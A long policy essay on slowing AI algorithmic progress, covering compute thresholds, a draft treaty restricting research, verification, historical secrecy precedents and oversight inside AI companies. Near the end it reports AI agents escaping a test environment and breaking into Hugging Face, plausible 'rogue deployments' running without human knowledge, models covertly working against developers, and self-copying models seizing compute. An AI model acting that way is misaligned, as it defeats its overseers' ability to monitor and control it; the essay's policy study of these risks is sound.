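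Distillation makes it hard to decide which compute to count. A threshold that counts only the student's training can miss a capable student, even if the student and its teacher together used more than the limit. The draft treaty deals with part of this problem by stopping the training of stronger teachers. But people already have copies of many models, and Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop them from using those copies.

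Distributed training would weaken any rule that relies on large runs happening in large data centres.

A new paradigm could make thresholds obsolete without warning. The formula for the time left assumes steady progress, which would give a regulator time to adjust. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute requirements 7.2-fold, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at 3× a year happening at once. The brain-like method that Byrnes expects would cause a far more abrupt drop. It might need about ten H100s, which even the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. If Byrnes is right, no practical threshold would work, because C₀ would already be below Cₘ when the first dangerous system appeared.

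### What monitoring still achieves

These weaknesses mostly concern what small groups could do later. Anyone who wants to build a more capable system by today's methods still needs a very large cluster. A government that monitored those clusters could see the most ambitious training runs, require tests before and after them, and stop one if the tests went badly. Heim and Pilz expect oversight of the largest developers to deal with the most severe risks "at least for a time". If the first dangerous system is built by today's methods, that time includes the point when building one first becomes possible.

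Monitoring can also show how quickly algorithmic progress is making a compute threshold less effective. Under the draft treaty, researchers could still train models with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP if inspectors approved. Inspectors could test these models each year to measure how much capability a fixed amount of compute produced. If capability rose faster than expected, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately lower the limits for 30 days. The lower limits would stay in place after that only if the United States and China agreed. These measurements would be valuable even without a ban, because regulators now rely on estimates of algorithmic progress that differ by a factor of twenty.

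Limits on chips restrict how much people can use a model as well as how they train it. If one copy of a dangerous model needs eight H100s, a group with sixteen could run two copies, while a company with 100,000 could run 12,500. This difference matters a great deal if the danger comes from thousands of copies working together, for instance on AI research, but little if one copy can do enormous harm.

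A cap on large clusters might also slow algorithmic progress, although Barnett's study of 36 innovations suggests that such a cap would have allowed more than half of them. Even a modest slowdown would help. If the compute needed fell by a factor of two each year instead of three, the 5.7 years would become nine.

These benefits depend on the monitoring working. The draft treaty would let companies keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish inference from training at thousands of sites. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could make sure that only slow connections were installed. Scher and colleagues expect tamper-resistant monitoring devices inside the chips to take another two to five years to develop. Where no other measure gave enough assurance, they would require operators to switch the chips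 off, and everyone would lose the benefits of using them.

Keeping the chips is also risky, because a country that left the agreement would have working hardware and might train a dangerous system before anyone could respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories would delay such a country by a decade or more, but they consider monitoring a better compromise.

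### Losses that governments could not reverse

Governments that do not want any of these restrictions now may still want to be able to impose them later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 developments that could remove this option and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He considers four reversible, such as states refusing to accept foreign inspectors, and six difficult to reverse, including losing track of existing chips or of new production. He considers the other five almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress; a new paradigm or a great increase in what models can do through inference; the development of a dangerous model; the release of such a model; and the release of one that can operate without people.

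Algorithmic progress belongs in this group because people can't unlearn a published method. Each improvement permanently reduces the computing power that later developers need for the same result, whereas a government can raise or lower a threshold and move chips to another building.

A dangerous model is hard to get rid of, even if its developer never releases it. Developers save copies of a large model's weights during training. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on one small disk. A company that deleted every copy could not prove to a rival country that it had done so. Once such a model existed, governments would also have to monitor inference, even on very small clusters. Barnett concludes that restraint has to begin before anyone trains one.

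Releasing a model's weights makes this worse, since thousands of people might download them within days. The last case is a model that can copy itself to new computers and obtain more computing power without help. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered extreme responses, such as disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the internet, and he thinks even these might not work.

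The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and some are debatable. He rates the loss of existing chips as difficult to reverse but also writes that their widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. That may be too pessimistic, because AI chips usually last only a few years. If governments controlled new production, a hidden stockpile would gradually lose its value. He also requires that governments be able to stop every dangerous system anywhere and prove it to each other, which is a demanding standard. A government that only wanted to slow development, or to make companies test their models, could tolerate some untracked chips and a good deal of algorithmic progress.

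Barnett's plan would let people keep using existing models, on the assumption that none of them is yet dangerous by his definition. That assumption has become harder to make, because the definition includes any system that can substantially help to develop a catastrophic one, and METR estimated in October 2026 that the use of AI accounted for most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace. Whether that help is substantial enough is a matter of judgement, and Barnett thinks governments may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it.

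He therefore recommends measures that cost little now and would be useful under almost any later policy. Governments could find out where existing chips are, require new ones to report their location, and keep chip-making equipment in countries likely to accept inspection. They could also encourage small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. Those customers could still do their work, and the hardware would stay where inspectors can find it.

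## Rules that restrict algorithmic research

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also restricts research, because monitoring chips does not stop people from finding and publishing better methods. Scher and colleagues concede that this is "normally a bad idea", but they include it because a limit on training would otherwise work only temporarily. If algorithms kept improving 3× a year, then after five years a run at the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, about the size of the largest runs of 2025. At 10× a year, this would take less than two and a half years, and Scher and colleagues want to be able to keep the halt in place for decades.

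### What the draft treaty would restrict

The treaty covers research that would bring the world materially closer to superintelligence or make the treaty itself harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- methods of training general-purpose AI that would significantly increase its capabilities or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- distributed training that would work outside monitored sites, and training methods designed to evade the compute thresholds
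- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The restrictions could extend beyond today's neural networks to other approaches, including brain-inspired AI, if these seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. They could therefore cover the kind of discovery Byrnes expects. Chip design is on the list partly because more efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide.

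Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or self-driving cars, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would divide restricted research into controlled research, which governments must monitor, and prohibited research, which they must prevent. Members could not fund, teach, publish or host prohibited work. The division could move these boundaries as the field changed, including at researchers' request, but the United States and China could each veto any change.

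The treaty's technical body would also keep a list of approved AI techniques. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only these techniques, and inspectors would read the code to check. Anyone who secretly discovered a better method therefore couldn't use it on a monitored cluster without revealing it.

Each country would need an agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punishes violations and gives people a secure way to report restricted discoveries they make by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics or now work on related ones. Each interviewee's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Officials could also track where these people work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could report anonymously. Governments would have to protect them and their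 families from retaliation, offer them asylum, and void any non-disclosure agreement that forbids such reports.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate the technological readiness of such measures. They see no technological obstacle to tracking key researchers, or to adding a ban on accelerating AI research to the specifications that companies write for their models' behaviour. They expect that defining and prohibiting dangerous lines of research, or monitoring researchers' computers, would take significant effort. A measure can be technologically ready without being politically feasible or effective. Tracking a few thousand people is technically easy, but many countries would find it hard to accept. A rule in one company's specification would not bind somebody who retrains an openly available model to ignore it.

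### Telling restricted research from the rest

None of these papers distinguishes permitted from prohibited research precisely enough to make the rules enforceable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) explicitly leaves that distinction to others, and the treaty assigns it to the Research Controls division.

If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, an earlier version of the wording from the website of a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, restricted any improvement to frontier methods that would make AI more capable, or more efficient to develop, deploy or use. This would have included a training trick that made a chatbot 5% cheaper to run. The current draft covers only "significant" gains in capability and "dramatic" savings in compute, so it may let too much through. In the experiments by Gundlach's team, one small change to the transformer, called SwiGLU,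 improved efficiency 1.17-fold, which is too small to be called dramatic. But seven gains of that size, if they multiplied, would equal a year of progress at a rate of 3× per year.

Research that only aims to save money can't be separated from capability research, because developers can use any compute it saves to train a better model. A regulator could ban savings above a certain size but would have to measure them, and small tests are a poor guide to how much compute a method will save in a large run when its savings depend on scale.

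The exemption for applications has a similar weakness. Google's researchers developed the transformer for translation, so a reviewer in 2017 could reasonably have classified it as an application. A regulator could instead ask whether a method also works on unrelated tasks. This would be a better test, but people often learn the answer only years after publication.

Data is even harder to regulate. An inspector might recognise a new training algorithm from its code, but a very good set of chemistry problems looks much like a textbook. Better data may have contributed more than better designs to recent progress, and the treaty's definition of frontier methods includes choosing and generating data. Scher acknowledges that inspectors could find improvements in data hard to detect and classify, and he suggests cruder rules, such as limits on how much AI-written text a training set may contain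 or which subjects it may cover.

Safety research also overlaps with capability research. Training models on human ratings of their answers, for example, was partly an attempt to make AI do what people want, but it helped to turn language models into successful products. Many safety researchers study the most capable models they can get, and a halt would leave them with old ones. The treaty allows its technical body to authorise exceptions, including training runs above the limit, for activities such as safety evaluations. This would suit a project with a clear purpose and a known compute budget, but it would work less well for exploratory research because reviewers would have to predict what the results might lead to.

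### How many people can advance the frontier

Scher and colleagues think it may be feasible to track a large share of the top researchers because there are so few of them. Their estimates depend on whom they count:

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People whom one laboratory head would trust with a very expensive training run | Under 150 |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 |
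| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 is based on published lists of contributors to six models, including 470 people for GPT-5 and 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. The six lists total 2,708, and the rest allows for companies that don't publish such lists. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many people governments would need to watch overall.

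Governments have tracked scientists' employment before. In 1994, the International Science and Technology Center began paying former Soviet nuclear researchers to do peaceful work, so they would not sell their skills to countries that wanted a bomb. A similar programme could employ AI researchers who lost their jobs because of the treaty.

Most people obey the law, and investors avoid illegal businesses. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier research a crime, the total effort going into it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. He calls this speculative, but under the formula for returns to research, a reduction of that size would greatly slow progress. If research effort has been growing 2.5-fold a year, another year at today's level adds about 92% to all the effort so far, while a year at a tenth of today's level adds only 9%. Ten years at a tenth of today's level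 would make algorithms 2.2 times as efficient if r = 1.2 (the value that fits progress of 3× a year), or five times as efficient if r = 2.5 (which fits 10× a year). Ten years of unrestricted progress at 3× a year would make them 59,000 times as efficient.

So a ban could preserve a compute threshold for a long time even if a tenth of the research continued. But the formula describes the average result of a lot of research, and can't predict a single lucky discovery. It also treats all effort as equally productive, whereas the people who continued might be exceptionally talented or have government support.

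Tracking people works best if progress comes from large teams at known companies, but someone who isn't on any of the lists might develop a brain-like algorithm. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret efforts, but they note that a new paradigm might require only a few researchers and commonly available hardware.

### Finding a secret state programme

Scher lists 28 measures for verifying or supporting compliance and considers whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering the most effective against hidden projects. He suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Some of the other measures are much weaker. Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening people, and a capable adversary could easily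 get several employees to sign a statement falsely denying banned research.

AI research seems harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes because it needs relatively few chips and data centres, which are its only conspicuous physical inputs. Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A secret programme would also need skilled people, at least for now, and Barnett thinks other countries might notice if a government recruited top researchers.

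A country that suspected another of cheating could ask for a challenge inspection. Inspectors would get access to the site within 24 hours, and each country would have to accept up to 20 inspections a year. But the treaty's Executive Council, whose founding members are the United States and China, has to approve every inspection by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't let countries refuse a challenge inspection, but no country has ever requested one. In practice, the two powers would have to rely mainly on their own intelligence agencies, and the treaty forbids each to obstruct the other's.

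Barnett points out that even a state that was complying might refuse to open its classified AI programmes to foreigners, and its rivals would then be unable to confirm its compliance.

Reviewing training code would limit what a secret programme could achieve. A government that discovered a better method using a few hidden chips could not use it in a monitored data centre. It would need a large secret one, which intelligence agencies would have a better chance of finding. Review is therefore a good defence against methods that need many chips, as most of the important ones so far have, but it would fail against a method that needed only a few.

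Mutual inspection could spread a dangerous discovery. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a rival plan for slowing AI, one commenter wanted Chinese officials always present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could secretly run it. The same could happen under MIRI's treaty, which would place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations.

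### When AI systems do the research

A secret project now needs both experts and chips, but Scher writes that it will need only chips once AI systems can do the research. Interviews and employment records would then reveal little, because the AI systems would have no career history and no conscience that might lead them to contact an inspector. If one copy of an AI researcher needed eight H100s, a hidden site with 1,000 could run 125 copies day and night.

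The treaty would let companies keep using existing models on the assumption that this was safe, because in August 2025 AI didn't obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the research. METR's findings at Anthropic have since made that doubtful. A treaty signed now would probably have to control what people use existing models for, as well as what new models they train.

Scher describes several ways to do this. Programs could scan users' prompts and the model's answers and flag restricted research. Chips could be designed to run only models on an approved list. For new models, the rules could limit computer code to 5% of the training data and set a maximum score on tests of AI research, though this would also make those models worse at ordinary programming. All these measures have weaknesses. Users can disguise a task, and no one can yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities.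 Film and music companies have tried for years to stop computers from playing unapproved copies, with little success. Monitoring inference gives strong assurance only if it covers nearly all relevant chips.

Automation does help governments in one way, because intensive surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people.

### Objections to restricting research

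*AI 2040*, by six authors including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (Axios, *First look*, 2026), describes how the United States and China might delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan would slow algorithmic progress but require companies to make their research public. When a commenter proposed criminal penalties for sharing ideas, one of its authors saw some benefits but said that restricting speech would probably make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and "safety cases" (arguments that a particular system is safe). The author was open to such restrictions if there were political will and a way to reduce this harm. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* compares four policies and predicts that public discussion of safety cases would be very well informed under full transparency and uninformed if algorithms are secret. However, full transparency gives up on keeping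 dangerous methods secure.

The commenter who wanted criminal penalties argued that most advances in AI spread because researchers gave them away, and cited Google's publication of the transformer. This is a strong argument against full transparency if a small group could use the next such idea. If using it would take a cluster that governments can see, publication does less harm and lets outsiders check the companies' claims. The *AI 2040* author said that a longer and stricter halt "might even be better" than the group's own plan.

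Others object to losing the benefits of better AI. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) calls a proposed ban, signed by more than 30,000 people, futile and potentially dangerous. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would sacrifice beneficial capabilities, but reply that people could still use existing models and develop specialised ones. That would preserve many benefits, but not those that depend on better general models. A medical researcher, for example, could keep using a general model from 2026 but might never get a better one. Whether the treaty is worth this loss depends mostly on the size of the danger. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it. A critic who thinks the chance is one in 10,000 could accept all their other arguments and still reject the treaty.

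A third group worries about government power. The AI policy researcher Seb Krier criticised *AI 2040* for central planning. *Our Response to Seb Krier on Plan A* replies that the plan uses markets where possible, for instance by letting companies trade a limited number of permits, but that limits on algorithmic progress are harder to set up this way. A regulator can issue permits for chips or FLOP because it can count them, but ideas have no such unit, so officials have to judge projects one by one, which gives them a lot of discretion. Scher warns that governments could misuse verification measures to repress political opponents or suppress legitimate research.

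Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is a greater threat to freedom, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is otherwise likely to arrive soon. If it is decades away, people would live under the surveillance for years without avoiding much danger. The safeguards would also be weakest in countries whose courts can't restrain the government, and the treaty can't work without some of those countries.

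Some people who want to slow AI down think governments could do so without banning research. Barnett and colleagues suggest that, under a worldwide moratorium on making AI chips, restrictions on research would help but might not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades. A participant in the *AI 2040* discussion similarly guesses that severe limits on the supply of chips could cause a delay of 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even if algorithmic research continued more slowly. Barnett is less optimistic, and concludes from his catalogue of innovations that managing algorithmic progress probably requires other measures, such as laws, alongside compute caps.

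### Earlier attempts to control knowledge

In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher says that governments have done such things before "to some extent", but warns against treating the proposal as normal. The closest precedents differ greatly in how long they lasted:

| Precedent | What it controlled | How long it held |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists' silence on fission | Papers about uranium and chain reactions | Failed in 1939, then held from 1940 to the end of the war |
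| US "born secret" doctrine | Information about nuclear weapons and the material for them | Since 1946, with leaks |
| US Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions in patent applications | Since 1951 |
| US export controls on cryptography | Encryption devices and software | For decades, until the government relaxed them between 1996 and 2000 |
| Asilomar pause | Some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) | About seven months, followed by guidelines |

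**Fission.** In February 1939, soon after the discovery of nuclear fission, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, reporting in March and April that fission releases more neutrons than it uses, so a chain reaction might be possible. Within days of the second paper, two physicists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about nuclear explosives. Physicists began consistently withholding results only in 1940, when many feared a German bomb and American journals agreed to let a committee review papers on uranium. But in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission, took this as a sign that they were probably building a bomb, and warned Stalin.

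Frontier AI also depends on a fairly small group of experts, and one laboratory that refuses to cooperate could ruin an agreement among the rest. But the physicists had a common enemy and little money at stake, whereas AI companies compete for large profits. AI researchers can also publish online without a journal's approval.

**Born secret.** The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes information about making nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out alone. In March 1979, the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had worked this out from interviews and unclassified documents. In September, a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the born-secret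 doctrine violates freedom of speech.

The doctrine has lasted partly because knowledge isn't enough to build a bomb. A country also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. Large numbers of AI chips play a similar role today, but they would no longer do so if algorithms improved so much that a few chips were enough. Nuclear secrecy also began when nearly everyone who understood the subject worked for a government. The basic methods of AI, by contrast, are already in public papers, and millions of people understand them.

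**Patents.** The Invention Secrecy Act allows the government to forbid inventors to disclose or even use what they describe in a patent application. The orders last a year unless the government renews them, and thousands are in force. Hundreds have covered cryptography over the decades. The law applies to inventors in private companies, as a ban on AI research would. But it depends on inventors applying for patents, and an AI company can use a new training method without telling anyone.

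**Cryptography.** Governments had good reason to want control of codes. *Restricting Dangerous Research* recounts how Britain gained key intelligence in the Second World War by breaking the German Enigma cipher. Until 1996, the United States classed encryption as a munition. When Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled the next year that computer code is speech, and in 1999 a panel of appeal judges agreed that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The appeal court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed most of the rules first.

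By then the controls were already failing. The developers of the encryption program PGP had published its code in 1995 as a printed book, which anyone could legally take abroad and scan. Online shops needed strong encryption, and foreign companies were willing to sell it.

AI research has most of the features that made these controls fail. People can copy its results for free, businesses want them, and an American ban on publishing code would face the same constitutional challenge. But encryption runs on any computer, while the most capable AI models still need many specialised chips to train. The cryptography rules also lost American companies sales to foreign competitors, and that commercial pressure would be weaker under a treaty that also bound China.

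**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments because nobody knew how dangerous they were. In February 1975, participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety guidelines. The guidelines still ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, but regulators loosened them within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated.

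AI resembles this case in that some of the field's own leaders raised the alarm while the size of the danger was uncertain. However, public agencies funded most of the biology and could withdraw the money from anyone who broke the rules, whereas private investors fund most frontier AI. The biologists also gave up very little, because they expected to resume work within months under safer conditions. MIRI suggests in its treaty that restrictions might end once researchers have spent years solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but nobody knows how many years that would take.

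## Secrecy, disclosure and oversight inside AI companies

No government has banned algorithmic research, and a handful of companies do most of it at the frontier. These companies decide which methods to publish, who may see their unpublished results, and how to use one model to build the next. Different decisions could slow the discovery or spread of better algorithms without a ban on research.

### Publishing less

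A company that keeps a method to itself delays its rivals, though they may still discover it on their own. Companies can do this without anyone's permission, and funders could require it of academics. OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, a year after Google published the design of the transformer. If Google had kept that design secret, OpenAI would have had to invent something similar first, which might have taken years.

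More recent secrets have not lasted as long. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and said that it had used reinforcement learning but not exactly how. Selling o1 still showed every competitor that the approach worked. Four months later, DeepSeek released a model of similar ability and published its training method. After that, OpenAI's secrecy made little difference, much as Szilard's request for secrecy in 1939 failed once Joliot-Curie published his papers.

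Knowledge also spreads when people change jobs. Even engineers who respect every confidentiality agreement remember which kinds of experiment tend to fail. Jacob Coxon spent three years pre-training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning over safety in September 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Such moves are common and legal. California, where both companies are based, doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

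### Guarding methods against theft

Governments could require companies to protect their methods better. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, lists them. Under one principle, government agencies or licensed organisations would test companies' security, including by simulating attacks on their model weights and algorithmic secrets.

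Weights are easier to guard than methods. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a company can protect them by limiting how much data leaves its network, but a training method may fit on one page. A limit on large transfers would not have stopped Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who took hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers. He pasted their contents into a notes program, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026.

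Google could have limited what he could take by letting each engineer see only a few projects. But researchers who can't see each other's results repeat failed experiments and miss useful combinations of ideas. These inefficiencies would help a government that wants slower progress.

In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (2026), Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. He suggests that Congress require companies to fix this before they train more powerful models. Such a law would only partly protect algorithms. Stolen weights reveal the network's design but not the training data or most of the training procedure, which a thief could still take separately.

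### Limits on distillation

A rival can also copy a model's abilities by asking it many questions and training on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long, the collection came to about 16 billion tokens, a thousandth of a 16-trillion-token training set. A usage limit strict enough to prevent this would also affect many paying customers.

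As Patel argues, a rival that copies a model's answers gets the benefits of good data but not the company's training tricks. If a company pays chemists to write out how they solve difficult problems, its model's answers will follow the same steps, but they won't reveal how the company adjusted the model's weights. A rival has to learn that from papers or former employees, steal it, or work it out independently. If Patel and Han are right that better data has recently contributed more than better training recipes, publishing less protects only the smaller part of the gains.

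Companies can make their models harder to copy by closing suspicious accounts and hiding a model's intermediate reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants governments to act against unauthorised distillation. Such a rule would not work for models whose weights anyone can download, because their developers can't see how people use them. Limits on distillation also mainly affect catch-up progress.

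### Measuring how far AI automates AI research

Inspectors who count chips can't see whether a company's algorithms have started to improve faster. Governments could instead require companies to report how much of their research AI systems do. A company might disclose how its researchers spend their time, how well AI agents do research tasks with and without human help, and how often those agents evade instructions. It could also report how it divides its research budget between computing power and salaries. The share spent on computing should rise as AI replaces staff, but it also rises when a company runs larger experiments, so regulators would need several measures together. Companies could give the most sensitive figures only to auditors or officials.

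Even a crude figure can be informative. Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code, for example, rests on two formulas that METR (2026) published. Let β be the share of time that researchers used to spend on code, g the factor by which AI speeds up each hour of coding, and σ the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. Research output then rises by a factor of

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)),

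and the amount of code rises by a factor of

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

Outsiders know that M is 8 but don't know g or σ. If β is one half, solving the two equations gives a U of 2.7 when σ is 0.5, 2.8 when σ is 1, and 2.9 when σ is 2. The estimate therefore hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work, unless σ is close to zero, but depends much more on whether the extra code is as useful as the old code. If useful code had grown only threefold, U would be about 1.7.

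Staff surveys are harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) recommends that companies publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. Companies should also state their leaders' estimates precisely, even if they have to keep some of the reasons secret.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In an early example of outside review, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The staff survey was too small, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. METR's *Updated Review of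 "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that much of the case rested on unpublished tests and internal monitoring, so other readers still could not check all of it.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Some companies have promised extra precautions once their models can accelerate research by a certain amount. Each company chooses its own threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it, and can change how it responds. Mowshowitz reports that after METR's November report on Anthropic, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy.

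Crossing that threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Many people had understood earlier versions of the policy as a promise to pause if safeguards fell behind. A participant in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) says that Anthropic employees described it that way more than a dozen times. In February 2026, the company dropped the idea of pausing on its own. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026). OpenAI's framework similarly allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Rodriguez, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, 2026).

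A government could set the thresholds instead. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that when a company exceeds a threshold, officials should encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would directly affect algorithmic research without banning it, but officials would have to decide which research was riskiest.

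### Outsiders inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety measures, report incidents and assess models' alignment during training. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Evaluators with this access could learn of an algorithmic breakthrough long before it appeared in a product.

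METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and studied them for its *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They cover much less than Altman promised. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), objects that the projects are short, that the assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large reinforcement learning run. None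 of the four has been assigned to measure how fast OpenAI's algorithms are improving.

The terms partly protect Apollo's independence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that evaluators have not received full employee-like access at either company, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

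### What Anthropic withheld from METR's report

METR had the same problem when it studied Anthropic. Its staff saw Anthropic's historical data on chip use, data efficiency, and algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning. Outside researchers can only estimate these from published models. METR could tell the public that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it could not share most of the evidence that had convinced it.

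Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material.

Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the decision in a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, saying the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He argued that this would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

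METR complained that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", The Indian Express reports. In the German translation of the report on uncutnews.ch, METR explains that much of the missing evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

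McCandlish's defence is reasonable for details of what caused the acceleration, because a competitor could copy them. It is weaker for the total gain in efficiency. If Anthropic announced that its algorithms had become ten times as efficient in a year, rivals would not learn how to do the same, although they might invest more in trying. His two reasons also support the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular redaction was made for safety or for profit.

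The public would have known less without METR, though. METR compared its evidence with the risk report Anthropic published in August and concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Relying on one assessor is still risky. Anthropic denied a few of METR's requests for data. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, but it depends on them for access to their models. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* (2026) refers to METR's "monopoly on trust". Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report, by subpoena if necessary. A regulator could also have a second team examine the same evidence and publish only whether it agreed, which would reveal nothing useful to competitors.

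### The call for a slower pace

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), stresses that they wanted the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. But The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) reports that one signatory from Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, though they preferred having a plan to panicking.

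Amodei went further in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was beginning to help build its own successors, and cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the website Hugging Face. He wrote that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. He proposed embedded evaluators first, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with other governments, including China's. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (quoted in The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, 2026).

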